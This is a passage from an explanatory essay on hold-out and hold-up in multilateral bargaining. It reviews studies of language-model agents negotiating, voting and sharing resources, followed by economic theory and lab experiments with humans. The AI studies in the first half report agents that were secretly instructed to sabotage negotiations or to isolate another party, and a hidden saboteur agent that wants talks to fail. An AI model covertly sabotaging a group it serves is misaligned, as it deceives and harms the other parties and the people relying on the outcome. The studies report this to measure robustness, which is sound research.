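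An earlier run of 60 games showed a larger effect, with agreements rising from 1 to 37. But in that run only the copy with the counts got the reminder about needing three votes, so it was unclear whether the counts or the reminder caused the increase. The main experiment therefore gave both copies the reminder.

Ali had previously compared unanimity with majority rule, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and lists of eight plans. In 12 of those games, the three groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan would have benefited all three. In these games, the proposer made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Each game had two versions of this last stage, one with the representatives' messages visible and one with only the plans visible, so there were 24 final votes under each rule.

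Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and at least one group lost points from each of them. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group. The veto protected the third group but did not help the representatives find the compromise. The two representatives who were not proposing made 24 counteroffers under unanimity, and none contained the compromise. In six other games where one plan was best for everybody, the groups always adopted it under both rules.

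This differs from the Qwen games, where a representative always asked for a workable plan and the proposer often ignored it. In the GPT-4.1 games, no representative other than the proposer suggested one. Ali later replayed the 12 unanimity games up to the final offer, but told the proposer how many groups would gain and instructed it to assume that each group would vote for a gain and against a loss. The proposer then chose the compromise in nine games, compared with one under the standard instructions. These offers did not go to a vote.

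All of these games were easier than most real negotiations. The payoffs were known, the list of plans was short, and the voters saw their payoff from the offer beside their fallback. One model played all three roles, so the results may not carry over to groups of different models. Ali tested the counts with real votes on only one model, and only under unanimity. A stronger model might do the counting without help.

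### Hundreds of possible deals

With four plans, a proposer can check each one against every fallback payoff. This becomes impractical when a deal covers several issues and each party keeps its preferences secret. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classroom exercise of this kind for language models. Six parties discuss a building project and choose one option on each of five issues, such as funding and location, which makes 720 deals possible.

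Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it needs. A deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum, including the developer and the funder, who have vetoes. Only 55 of the 720 deals pass this test, and 12 satisfy all six parties. After 24 turns of discussion, the developer's agent names a final deal, and a program compares it with the minimum scores. There is no final vote, so nobody can hold out at that stage.

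With the best prompt the researchers found, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%. The agent playing the developer proposed a successful deal at some point in every game, so in about one game in five it later moved away from one. The success rate fell to 60% when the prompt no longer told the agents to work out what the others wanted.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried a mechanical procedure without a language model. Each party in turn changed the latest deal, one issue at a time, until the deal met that party's minimum. This succeeded in 37% of cases and satisfied all six parties in 28%. GPT-4 was far better than this procedure at finding a deal for five parties but only slightly better at finding one for all six.

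Instructing an agent to be greedy lowered the success rate to 57% when the agent was one of the parties seeking to restrict the project, and to 27% when it was the developer, which had the last word. Secretly instructing one party to sabotage the talks lowered the rate to 63%, or to 58% when the researchers named another party for it to isolate. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4, which has long been out of date.

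Later work found problems with the test as well. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with other models. They confirmed that greedy and hostile agents harm the group, but found that models' relative performance varied from game to game, so the test doesn't rank them clearly. They also found faults in the scoring program. For example, if the developer's agent failed to give a usable final deal, the program counted its last usable one instead, which inflated the success rate.

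In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) built a successor in which the agents do vote. Five parties take turns proposing a deal, for at most 15 rounds, and the first deal to get four votes passes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. If it always votes no, a deal passes only when all four honest parties accept it, so they are in effect bargaining under unanimity. Every game has at least one deal that gives all four at least their fallback payoff.

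In the main version, groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 47% of games and groups of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 94.5%, so not all recent models fail this often.

The Gemini and Grok groups often put acceptable deals to a vote. When an honest agent proposed a deal that met all four honest parties' fallback payoffs, it passed only 9% of the time with Gemini and 11% with Grok. Two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard and demand more than their fallback payoff. These two rejected 72% of the offers above that payoff in the Gemini groups and 81% in the Grok groups.

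Sarker and colleagues treat any refusal of an offer above the voter's fallback payoff as a strategic hold-out. That fits agents told to bargain hard, but it probably overcounts hold-outs. In some of the agents' private notes on their reasoning, an honest agent expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal was lost, although four votes were enough to pass it. An agent that votes no for this reason isn't asking for better terms. The two kinds of refusal would look the same in the payoffs and votes, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model voted as it did.

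The agents could also score how much they trusted each other over a series of games. Most agents soon identified the saboteur, but the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate. Explicit advice on how to use the scores helped Grok. In games with only one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to as much as 68.5% with scores and advice.

Even when agents agree, they may miss terms that both sides would have preferred. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) compares the total gain from contracts between AI buyers and sellers with the largest total the two sides could have reached. The agents reached agreement easily, but Anthropic's Claude came close to the largest total in only 21.2% of 160 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Measuring only whether the parties signed would miss this shortfall.

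### Agreeing when nothing is at stake

Talks can fail even when the agents' interests don't conflict. In the number game of *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the agents have to settle on the same whole number. None has a stake in which one, so the design rules out holding out for a better deal. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent announces a number with a reason, sees what the others announced, and votes on whether to stop. The final number must be one that an agent started with, and the game times out after 50 rounds.

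Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model played 600 of these games without any saboteurs, and only 41.6% succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

Every agent could see every number, so they could have agreed in the second round by all adopting the lowest number from the first. But they had no shared rule for doing this, so each had to guess how the others would adjust.

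Suspicion made agreement harder. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of games when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in 59.1% when it said some agents might be malicious, though there were none in either case. The success rate fell further when saboteurs were added to groups of eight honest agents. These groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad answer.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a remedy from older work on unreliable computer networks. Before an agent saw the other agents' proposals, a filter removed a fixed number of the highest and lowest. Among 15 honest copies of Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model, the filter raised the success rate to nearly 100%, even with several saboteurs.

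The filter also helped in ten trials without saboteurs, where the agents agreed every time with it and six times without it. This suggests that a wide spread of proposals was itself an obstacle, though ten trials is a small number. In the other trials, the saboteurs proposed numbers near the ends of the range, where the filter was bound to catch them. Anand and Pappas note that a more careful saboteur could get past it by proposing moderate numbers.

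The filter would be a poor fit for bargaining. An extreme proposal carries no useful information in the number game, but in a negotiation it may come from the one party with an unusually high fallback payoff, and a unanimous agreement still needs that party's consent.

Agents converge more easily when they can argue about which answer is right. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three different models solve problems and then exchange their reasoning. The models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school mathematics and 4.1 on harder competition problems. Even then, a majority vote after the first round could be misleading. In one example, two of the three models first answered 17, but after the exchange two of the three answered 13, which was correct.

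### Deadlock over shared resources

Agents can also block one another without negotiating. Suppose two agents each need the same processors and network link to run a computing job. One reserves the processors and waits for the link, while the other reserves the link and waits for the processors. Neither has asked for payment, but the situation resembles a double hold-out because each won't release something the other needs.

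*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the classic version of this problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, none can eat unless one of them puts a fork down.

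Each philosopher was a copy of the same model. At every step it could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. The standard prompt told the agents to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's total number of meals, and share the meals fairly, so none of them had a reason to hold out. The table shows how often they deadlocked when they could not send messages. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 games, including games in which time ran out.

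| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, no model did better than random choice, and most did much worse. Copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same move, which causes deadlock. Random choice makes the moves differ, and taking turns had the same effect for most models. The Claude agents were an exception because they often waited until time ran out.

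Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. One was to let the agents exchange messages before each move. A single round of messages made almost no difference, and 87% of games still deadlocked. With three rounds, none of 20 games deadlocked, and with five rounds, one did. A likely reason is that agents who write at the same time may all announce the same plan. They then need a second round to notice the clash and a third to settle who will change. The agents did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time.

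The other main remedy was an ordering rule in the prompt. Even-numbered philosophers had to take the right fork first, and odd-numbered philosophers the left. A philosopher whose first fork was taken had to wait. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold a fork on the same side, and this rule makes that impossible. None of the 20 games with the rule deadlocked.

The ordering rule also produced more meals per step than three rounds of discussion (0.73 against 0.56) and required no extra messages, but it shared the meals less equally. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the rule scored 0.41 and discussion scored 0.69. No agent in this game had instructions to get more meals for itself. If they all did, they would have reason to bargain over which rule to use.

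Doubling the group from five to ten dining philosophers cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, whereas larger groups did worse in the number game. The effect of group size depends on the task. The philosophers deadlock only if they all make the same choice, so one different move is enough to prevent it. In the number game, the group succeeds only if every agent makes the same choice. A unanimous vote resembles the number game because one differing choice is enough to make it fail.

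### Procedures that put more offers to a vote

Timing and the order of moves matter in negotiation too. In the Qwen games, only the proposer decided what went to a vote, and the request was not binding. Designers of automated negotiation systems have developed procedures that don't give one party this control.

Reyhan Aydoğan and colleagues described one in 2017, the stacked alternating offers protocol. It extends Rubinstein's alternating offers to any number of parties:

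1. The parties take turns in a fixed order, and the first one makes an offer.
2. The next party accepts that offer, replaces it with an offer of its own, or walks away, which ends the talks.
3. The turn passes on in the same way. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other parties have accepted it one after another.
4. If the deadline arrives first, everyone gets the fallback payoff.

In the game from the first table, the proposer could still open with plan 2. But the second representative could replace that offer with plan 1, so it would no longer have to choose between a loss and the fallback. If the third representative accepted plan 1, the first could either accept it for 51 points or replace it with plan 4.

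This does not guarantee an agreement. The third representative prefers plan 2 and might keep proposing it until time runs out. The deadline also brings back some of the original problem, because eventually there is time for only one more offer, and whoever makes it is in the same position as the sole proposer in Ali's game. If that party misjudges how the others will vote, the negotiation ends without an agreement.

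Aydoğan and colleagues also described a version in which every party makes an offer and then all of them vote on each one. This would probably have helped in the Qwen games, where the requesting party always named a plan that everyone could accept. It would have helped little in the GPT-4.1 games, where the representatives hardly ever suggested the compromise. Groups in Sarker and colleagues' game also took turns proposing, and many still failed to agree.

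Another approach is to take the drafting away from the parties. In 2003, Mark Klein and colleagues studied a procedure in which a mediator keeps revising a single text. It suits contracts with many interacting issues, where the parties could never examine all the combinations:

1. The mediator proposes a complete draft, which may be random.
2. Each party votes to accept or reject it.
3. If everyone accepts, the draft becomes the current text. Otherwise the mediator goes back to the last text that everyone accepted.
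4. The mediator changes a small part of the current text and calls another vote.
5. After a fixed number of votes, the current text becomes the agreement.

The parties never have to reveal their payoffs or think of a compromise themselves. In the same game, suppose the mediator starts from the fallback and proposes the other plans as revisions, one at a time. Plan 2 fails because the requesting group would lose points, but plan 4 passes. The mediator then tries plan 1, which would raise the total from 154 points to 169, but the first representative rejects it because its own group would drop from 57 to 51. The talks end at plan 4, though they would have ended at plan 1 if the mediator had tried it first.

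So the order of the drafts affects who gets what, and parties that accept only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre text. This is a serious problem in a large contract, where reaching a much better text may require passing through one that is slightly worse for somebody. Klein and colleagues therefore considered parties that sometimes accept a loss. If a revision would cost a party L points, the party accepts it with probability

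p = e^(−L/T),

where T is a number that starts high and falls as the talks go on. A loss of 6 points has about a 55% chance of acceptance when T is 10, but only a 5% chance when T is 2. The parties explore widely at first and become more selective towards the end.

If all the parties sometimes accept revisions that leave them worse off, they tend to reach better contracts than if none does. But a party that accepts only improvements while the others tolerate losses can steer the contract in its own favour. Each party therefore has a reason to accept only improvements, even though they would all do better if none of them did so. Klein and colleagues suggested having the parties mark each vote as strong or weak, so that the mediator could sometimes keep a revision despite a weak objection. A party could then mark all its objections as strong, unless the mediator limited how often it could do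 so.

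## Holding out when every piece is needed

A vote commits all the parties at once, but a buyer often collects the consents it needs one at a time. A developer buys a row of houses plot by plot, and the assembler in the computing job might sign with the five owners over several weeks. The order of signing then affects how much each party gets, because the consents are complements: each is worth more to the assembler once it has the others. In the computing job, four consents are worth nothing, while all five together are worth $100k.

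### The last signature costs the most

Suppose again that the fallback payoffs are zero and everyone knows all the figures. The assembler meets the owners in a fixed order. At each meeting, the two sides split equally whatever they stand to gain from signing. The assembler pays on signature and can't get the money back if the job falls through.

We can find the prices by working backward from the last meeting. By then the assembler has four consents, and it collects $100k if the last owner signs and nothing otherwise. Its payments to the other four don't affect this bargain, because it can't recover them whether or not the last owner signs. The two sides therefore split the full $100k equally, and the last owner gets $50k.

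At the fourth meeting, both sides foresee that the assembler will have only $50k left after paying the last owner, so the fourth owner gets half of that, $25k. By the same reasoning, the third owner gets $12.5k, the second $6.25k and the first $3.125k. The assembler keeps the remaining $3.125k. An owner that moves from first to last gets 16 times as much.

Holding out can prevent a worthwhile job altogether, as well as shrink the assembler's margin. Suppose each owner could rent out its input elsewhere for $12k, and the assembler has no use for an input without the other four. The job would still create a surplus of $40k. By the same reasoning, the last owner gets $56k, the fourth $28k and the third $14k. That leaves $2k for the first two owners and the assembler, but neither owner will sign for less than $12k. The assembler foresees this and never opens talks.

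Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, derive the general condition. Let V be the value of the finished project, n the number of owners, R what each piece is worth to its owner, and v what a single piece is worth to the buyer. The buyer starts only if

V ≥ nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v).

The project is worth doing whenever V exceeds nR, here $60k, but with v = 0 the buyer starts only if V is at least $372k. If the buyer could rent out a spare input for the same $12k as its owner, v would equal R, the second term would vanish, and every worthwhile project would go ahead. Miceli and Segerson therefore attribute the waste to the cost of being stuck with an incomplete set. The waste arises in their model even without private information, haggling costs or stubborn owners.

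### Paying only if everyone signs

The assembler can avoid that risk by promising to pay each owner only if all five sign. Earlier promises then reduce what the last owner can bargain over. If the first four owners have contracts totaling $90k, the last signature is worth only $10k to the assembler.

Nash's solution gives the new prices. If the first owner's contract is for x (in thousands of dollars), 100 − x remains. Each of the four later meetings halves what is left, so the assembler ends up with (100 − x)/16. The product of the two sides' gains is

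x(100 − x)/16,

which is largest at x = 50. The first owner now gets $50k, the second $25k, and so on down to $3.125k for the last. The assembler's share is still $3.125k, but it has lost its exposure. With payment on signing, a refusal at the last meeting would have cost it the $46.9k it had already paid.

Miceli and Segerson instead find that all six parties get equal shares, $16.7k each, when the assembler can cancel the contracts or holds options to buy at a fixed price. The two answers differ in how they treat later prices. If the first owner gets an extra dollar, the assembler loses only about six cents, because the later owners absorb the rest. Nash's solution takes this into account, so it gives the first owner more. Miceli and Segerson set each price as though the others were fixed, which makes everyone's gain equal. Their approach fits five negotiations running in parallel, whereas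 Nash's solution fits a sequence in which each owner sees the earlier contracts.

The table shows the three divisions in thousands of dollars.

| | Paid on signing | Paid if all sign (Nash product) | Paid if all sign (other prices fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 3.1 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Second owner | 6.3 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Third owner | 12.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Fourth owner | 25 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Last owner | 50 | 3.1 | 16.7 |
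| Assembler | 3.1 | 3.1 | 16.7 |

When the inputs could earn $12k each, the assembler would not start the job without conditional payment. With it, the assembler keeps $1.25k by the Nash product and $6.7k by the other method, so starting is worthwhile under either. Miceli and Segerson point out that conditional contracts also have a drawback, because an owner that can't be sure of the sale may put off investments that depend on it.

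### Why owners wait

So far the order of signing has been fixed. If owners can choose when to negotiate, and the assembler pays on signing, each owner would like the others to go first.

An example with two owners shows how this leads to delay. In each round, each owner decides whether to come to bargain. If both come, a coin toss decides who signs first. The first to sign gets $25k and the second gets $50k, so each can expect $37.5k. If only one comes, it signs at once and the other gets $50k a round later, which is worth $45k with a discount factor of 0.9. The owner that came gets only $22.5k, because the delay also shrinks the gain it splits with the assembler. If neither comes, they face the same choice in the next round.

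An owner should stay away if it expects the other to come, but if it expects the other to stay away forever, it should come, because waiting would only postpone its $22.5k. If both know which of them will give in, they lose just one round. But if nothing singles out either owner, in equilibrium each comes at random, with about a 10% chance per round. On average, about four rounds pass before either comes. Each owner can expect about $24k, far less than if both had come at once.

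Menezes and Pitchford (2004), in *A model of seller holdout*, study this choice for two sellers who can stay out of talks. Hold-out in their model means that at least one seller is missing from the first round. It occurs in equilibrium only if the objects are complements, and stronger complementarity makes it both more likely and more wasteful. The waste depends on the sellers' ability to come back later. In *The Hold-Out Problem* (2000), Menezes and Pitchford note that a developer who knew every owner's valuation could simultaneously make each owner a take-it-or-leave-it offer equal to that owner's valuation. The owners would accept, and the developer would keep the whole surplus.

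Delay can also arise when the buyer meets the owners one at a time. Cai (2000) models one party that bargains with each of the others in turn and pays cash on agreement. Even though no one has private information, patient parties may take a long time to finish. The delay can grow quickly with the number of parties, and a large group may never agree.

Conditional payment doesn't remove this problem. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (Cai, 2003) lets the buyer move back and forth between sellers to play them off against each other. Some equilibria still involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players. According to *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009), the buyer in Cai's model pays only if production goes ahead, and its payoff approaches zero as the number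 of sellers grows. The $3.125k in the computing job fits this result and would halve again with a sixth owner.

Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta find that the outcome depends heavily on whether owners can see each other's offers. In their model, the buyer and the owners take turns making offers, and the buyer makes its offers to all the owners at once. The buyer pays each owner on signing and can quit for a small fallback payoff. An owner that refuses while all the others accept becomes the last one needed and can then bargain alone with the buyer, as in Rubinstein's game. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the five computing firms could therefore insist on $47.4k, for a total of $237k on a $100k job.

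The buyer quits in the first round if offers are secret, but public offers allow an equilibrium in which the project goes ahead in the second round and the buyer keeps nearly half of the project's value. In this equilibrium, the buyer offers every owner zero. All but one accept, and the remaining owner gets about half the value a round later. The others accept because they expect the buyer to quit if a second owner refuses, which would leave them with nothing anyway. This threat fails when offers are secret, because the buyer might have a private deal with another owner that makes it worth staying. Public offers don't guarantee an efficient outcome, however, since the same game also has inefficient equilibria.

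Hold-out is a weaker threat when the last piece adds less. Suppose the computing job could run on any four of its five inputs and still be worth $60k. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model then has an equilibrium in which the buyer gets the entire $100k, even with secret offers. Once the buyer has four inputs, it would rather finish with those than haggle over the fifth, so an owner who refuses gets nothing.

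### Separate prices for one shared resource

Owners can block each other even without negotiating. Suppose many clients want to use the five inputs, and the values they place on a run are spread evenly between zero and $100k. Each owner posts a price for its input without knowing the others' prices. A client must pay all five owners to do a run.

Measure money in units of $100k, and let P be the sum of the prices. The share of clients willing to pay is then 1 − P, so an owner that charges p earns p(1 − P). If it raises its price slightly, it gains that amount from each of the 1 − P clients who still buy, but loses p from each client it drives away. The two effects balance when p = 1 − P. The same holds for every owner, so with n owners P = np, and

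p = 1/(n + 1).

| Number of owners | Price of each input | Total price | Clients who buy | Owners' combined revenue per potential client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50k | $50k | 50% | $25k |
| 2 | $33.3k | $66.7k | 33% | $22.2k |
| 5 | $16.7k | $83.3k | 17% | $13.9k |
| 10 | $9.1k | $90.9k | 9% | $8.3k |

Five separate owners charge a total of 5/6 and sell to 1/6 of the clients, whereas a single owner of all the inputs would charge 1/2 and sell to 1/2 of them. The clients are worse off with five owners, and so are the owners, who together earn little more than half as much as a single owner would. Each owner ignores the revenue that the other four lose when it raises its price. They would all gain by cutting their prices together, for example by pooling the inputs, but none would gain by cutting its price alone.

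The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out this problem in 1838, for a brass manufacturer that buys copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. In 1998, the law professor Michael Heller named the wider pattern the tragedy of the anticommons. He had noticed that Moscow's streets were full of busy kiosks while many shops behind them stood empty. So many agencies and private parties had rights over each shop that a retailer could hardly get permission from all of them.

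The name refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people may use a resource and nobody can keep the others out, whereas in an anticommons too many people can. Buchanan returned to the subject with Yong Yoon in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), which shows that the two problems are symmetric. Suppose five firms can each send as much traffic as they like over a shared network link, and each unit of traffic is worth 1 − Q, where Q is the total traffic. A firm that sends q gets q(1 − Q). This is the price-setting formula with quantities in place of prices, so each firm sends 1/6. Total use is 5/6, and each unit is worth only 1/6.

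The firms get 5/36 in total, exactly what the five price-setting owners earn. A single owner would choose 1/2 in either case and get 1/4. One group uses the resource too much and the other too little, but both waste the same share of its value to them. (With posted prices, the clients lose as well.)

Evidence of an anticommons can be hard to find because it consists of things that did not happen. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1998 that overlapping patents could hold back biomedical research in this way. Critics have replied with surveys of scientists, which did not find the effect.

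### Refusing because the others can go ahead

A party may also free-ride, refusing because it expects the others to go ahead without it and let it share the benefit. This can look like hold-out, but a hold-out can extract money only because the others need its consent.

Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson analysed free-riding in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). The Coase theorem is the claim that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient result. Dixit and Olson added a stage before the bargaining in which each party decides whether to take part.

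Suppose a security tool costs $40k and is worth $15k to each of the five computing firms, including any that don't pay for it. Three firms are enough to cover the cost. If exactly three join, each pays $13.3k and gains $1.7k, while the other two gain $15k each. A firm should join if it expects exactly two others to join, and stay out if it expects three or four.

If all five firms decide independently and use the same strategy, each joins with a probability of about 19% in equilibrium. At least three join only about 5% of the time, so the firms nearly always fail to buy a tool that would be worth $75k to the group. Because too few firms join, smooth bargaining among those that do makes no difference.

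A unanimity rule removes the incentive to free-ride. If the firms will buy the tool only when all five take part, each gains $7k by joining and nothing by staying out. But each firm now has a veto, so it could hold out, refusing to join until the others pay it.

Real projects often combine the two. *Land-Assembly and Externalities* describes developments that raise the value of neighbouring plots the developer didn't buy. An owner may refuse to sell in order to be next door to the finished project, and the developer must then offer enough to make up for that benefit too. In an experiment summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a project needed several owners to sell, but those who refused could earn more if enough others sold. The summary calls this a hold-out problem, though the incentive is closer to free-riding. The researchers tried promising willing sellers a bonus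 if too few others agreed. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the project went ahead.

### What people do when a buyer needs every plot

Economists have tested hold-out in the laboratory since at least 2009, usually with students playing a land buyer and several owners. Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions that varied the form of bargaining, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Hold-out was common in all six and profitable on average. Both sides bargained harder when they had several rounds and more gently when delay was costly. Still, nearly all deals in the versions with several rounds eventually went through, and less was wasted than with a single round.

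Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, compared immediate payment with conditional payment. One buyer needed units from four sellers, and they had 12 minutes to trade and exchange messages. Hold-out reliably caused large losses. Conditional contracts helped the parties reach a deal but did not make buyers significantly better off. This result is closer to the Nash-product column in the table above than to the equal shares, though the contracts may have had an effect on buyers that was too small for the experiment to detect.

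The sellers knew that timing mattered. Collins and Isaac sorted the chat messages by content, and most of those about a joint strategy among sellers were about the order in which to commit, particularly who would sell last. Sellers also colluded more often when payment was conditional. Collins and Isaac suggest this may be because conditional contracts let sellers split the earnings more equally.

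But going last isn't always best in practice. In an experiment where a buyer met two sellers in turn, any advantage under immediate payment went to the first seller, and most participants said they would rather go first. The theory depends on sellers reasoning backwards from the final meeting, which people may not do.

How often deals fail depends heavily on the experiment's design. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports an average failure rate of 9.8% in earlier experiments, ranging from zero to 59.4%. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) points out that in most of these experiments, sellers had a cost of selling and earned nothing from keeping their plot. They could make money only by demanding more than their cost, which may have encouraged hold-out.

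In Winn and McCarter's experiment, one buyer needed inputs from two sellers. Each input was worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller if kept, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer. Everyone knew these ranges, but each participant knew only their own value. The buyer made private offers for up to five rounds and paid only if both sellers accepted. Each failed round reduced everyone's earnings by 5%.

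Over 45 negotiations, participants lost 18.1% of their potential earnings, which include the value of inputs the sellers kept. Delay caused more than four-fifths of the loss. Winn and McCarter count a case as strategic hold-out if the highest offer a seller refused was more than the input was worth to that seller. This happened in 22.6% of cases. By contrast, 60% of the buyers' final offers were below the level that would have maximized their expected profit. A deal would have created a surplus in 32 of the negotiations, and 9 of these failed. In 4 of the 9, neither seller had refused a profitable offer.

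Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers "hold out" more than sellers do, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, their standard for a good offer comes from a game with only one round, and they give no precise prediction for later rounds, when a low offer might be a sensible way to bargain. Second, by their definition, a seller can hold out only after receiving an offer above the input's value, so when offers are low, we can't tell how many sellers would have refused a better one.

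Hold-out fell greatly in another version, where the buyer had a substitute: a third seller whose input was worth 80% as much as the pair. The share of cases in which a seller had refused a profitable offer fell to 6.7%, and the overall loss fell to 11.5%. Winn and McCarter also describe a 2011 experiment by Cadigan and colleagues in which the buyer needed only two of three plots. None of the 64 groups failed, and they took an average of 1.85 of the ten rounds allowed.

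No published experiment appears to have tested language-model agents where an assembler needs every owner's consent and the owners choose when to sign. The hard bargainers in Sarker and colleagues' game voted on whole packages, so none could sign early or late, and no money changed hands before a deal passed. The computing job could test this directly. Five owner agents would take turns choosing whether to sign or pass, with payment on signing in some runs and conditional payment in others. Agents that reason backwards should pass when the assembler pays on signing. They should hurry to sign first when payment is conditional and each owner sees the earlier contracts.

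## Investing before the others have agreed

The owners in the previous section already had the inputs that the assembler wanted. A party that must spend money on the project before the others agree to terms is in a weaker position, because it is exposed to hold-up. Even if the others ask only for an equal share of the gains, a good investment can become unprofitable for the party that made it.

### When a good investment doesn't pay

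Suppose one of n parties can make an investment that costs c and raises the surplus by v. Afterwards, all n parties must consent to a division, and they share the surplus equally, as parties with equal vetoes do in the standard models. The investor's share rises by v/n, but it bears the whole cost. It therefore invests only if

v/n > c.

The group as a whole gains from the investment whenever v is greater than c, but the investor would lose by it if v lies between c and nc.

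In the computing job, suppose the network firm can spend $30k on a faster link that would make the job worth $100k more. Its share would rise by only $20k, so it would lose $10k by building the link. It doesn't build it, and the five firms together miss a net gain of $70k. The firm would invest if there were three veto holders, because its share would rise by $33.3k, but not if there were four, because its share would rise by only $25k.

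The loss occurs because the network firm spends money before the firms bargain. If they bargained first, they would take the $30k cost into account and divide the net gain of $70k. The network firm would recover its $30k, and each firm would come out $14k ahead.

The problem gets worse if every firm has such an investment to make. If all five invested, the surplus would rise by $500k, and each firm would get $100k for its $30k, a net gain of $70k. But a firm that kept its $30k while the other four invested would gain $80k. So no firm invests, although all of them would be far better off if they all did.

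Often a party also chooses how much to spend. Suppose spending x thousand dollars adds 20√x thousand dollars to the surplus. The group gains most if the party spends $100k, which adds $200k. But an investor that gets a fifth of the added value keeps 4√x − x thousand dollars after its spending, which is largest at x = 4, so it spends $4k and adds $40k. In general, an investor that gets 1/n of the added value stops when another dollar would add less than n dollars to the surplus, although the group would gain from every dollar that adds more than one.

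The investor is better protected if its investment would be useful without the others. Suppose the network firm could rent the new link to outside customers for f thousand dollars if the talks failed. Its fallback payoff rises by f, the surplus rises by only 100 − f, and under Nash's solution the firm gains

f + (100 − f)/5 = 20 + 0.8f.

It invests if f is more than 12.5. Hold-up is therefore worst for relationship-specific investments, which have little or no value outside the deal.

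### Why contracts leave gaps

The firms could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the cost. If each firm paid $6k of the $30k, the network firm would build the link and each firm would gain $14k. Much of the theory of hold-up is about why parties can't always write such a contract, and what they can do instead.

The economist Oliver Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two firms can sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal for many years. But the contract will be incomplete, because it can't cover everything that might happen. When something unexpected happens, the firms have to bargain again, and by then the plant has already been built next to the mine. A contract also helps little with things no court can check, such as how much care an engineer took in tuning a link to a particular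 job.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian pointed out in 1978 that a partner can demand up to the difference between what an asset earns in the relationship and what it would earn in its next best use. They argued that firms often avoid this by bringing both sides under one owner. Their best-known case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under an exclusive contract. Demand rose sharply in 1920, and by their account Fisher Body exploited the contract until General Motors bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase disputed this history in 2000. Oliver Williamson similarly argued that firms tend to replace market contracts with common ownership when investments are highly specific to one relationship.

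A merger doesn't end the bargaining by itself, since the people who run the mine may still want more from the people who run the plant. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Hart explained that the owner of an asset decides on every use that the contract leaves open. This raises the owner's fallback payoff, f in the calculation above, and so gives it more reason to invest. But the party that gives up the asset now has less reason to invest, so the best owner depends on whose investment matters more. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore use the same approach to study how ownership affects employees as well as owners.

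In this theory, shared vetoes can discourage investment. Suppose the network firm's link works only with a particular switch. If the network firm owns the switch, it can rent out the link for $25k when the talks fail, so it gains $40k from the investment and builds the link. If it owns the switch jointly with the dataset firm, either firm can block the rental. The network firm can no longer count on that income, so its gain falls back to $20k and it doesn't build.

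*When Should Control Be Shared?* notes that this line of theory implies parties should never share control, yet vetoes are common in business. Lenders, for instance, often limit a company's right to sell its assets. Shared control presumably has benefits that the basic theory leaves out, such as stopping one party from using the asset in a way that harms another.

### Options, and how renegotiation undoes them

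An option contract can protect an investment even if no court can tell whether the investor made it. Suppose a seller can spend $8k to adapt a unit for one buyer. The unit is worth $10k to the buyer as it is, $22k once adapted, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it therefore creates a net gain of $4k.

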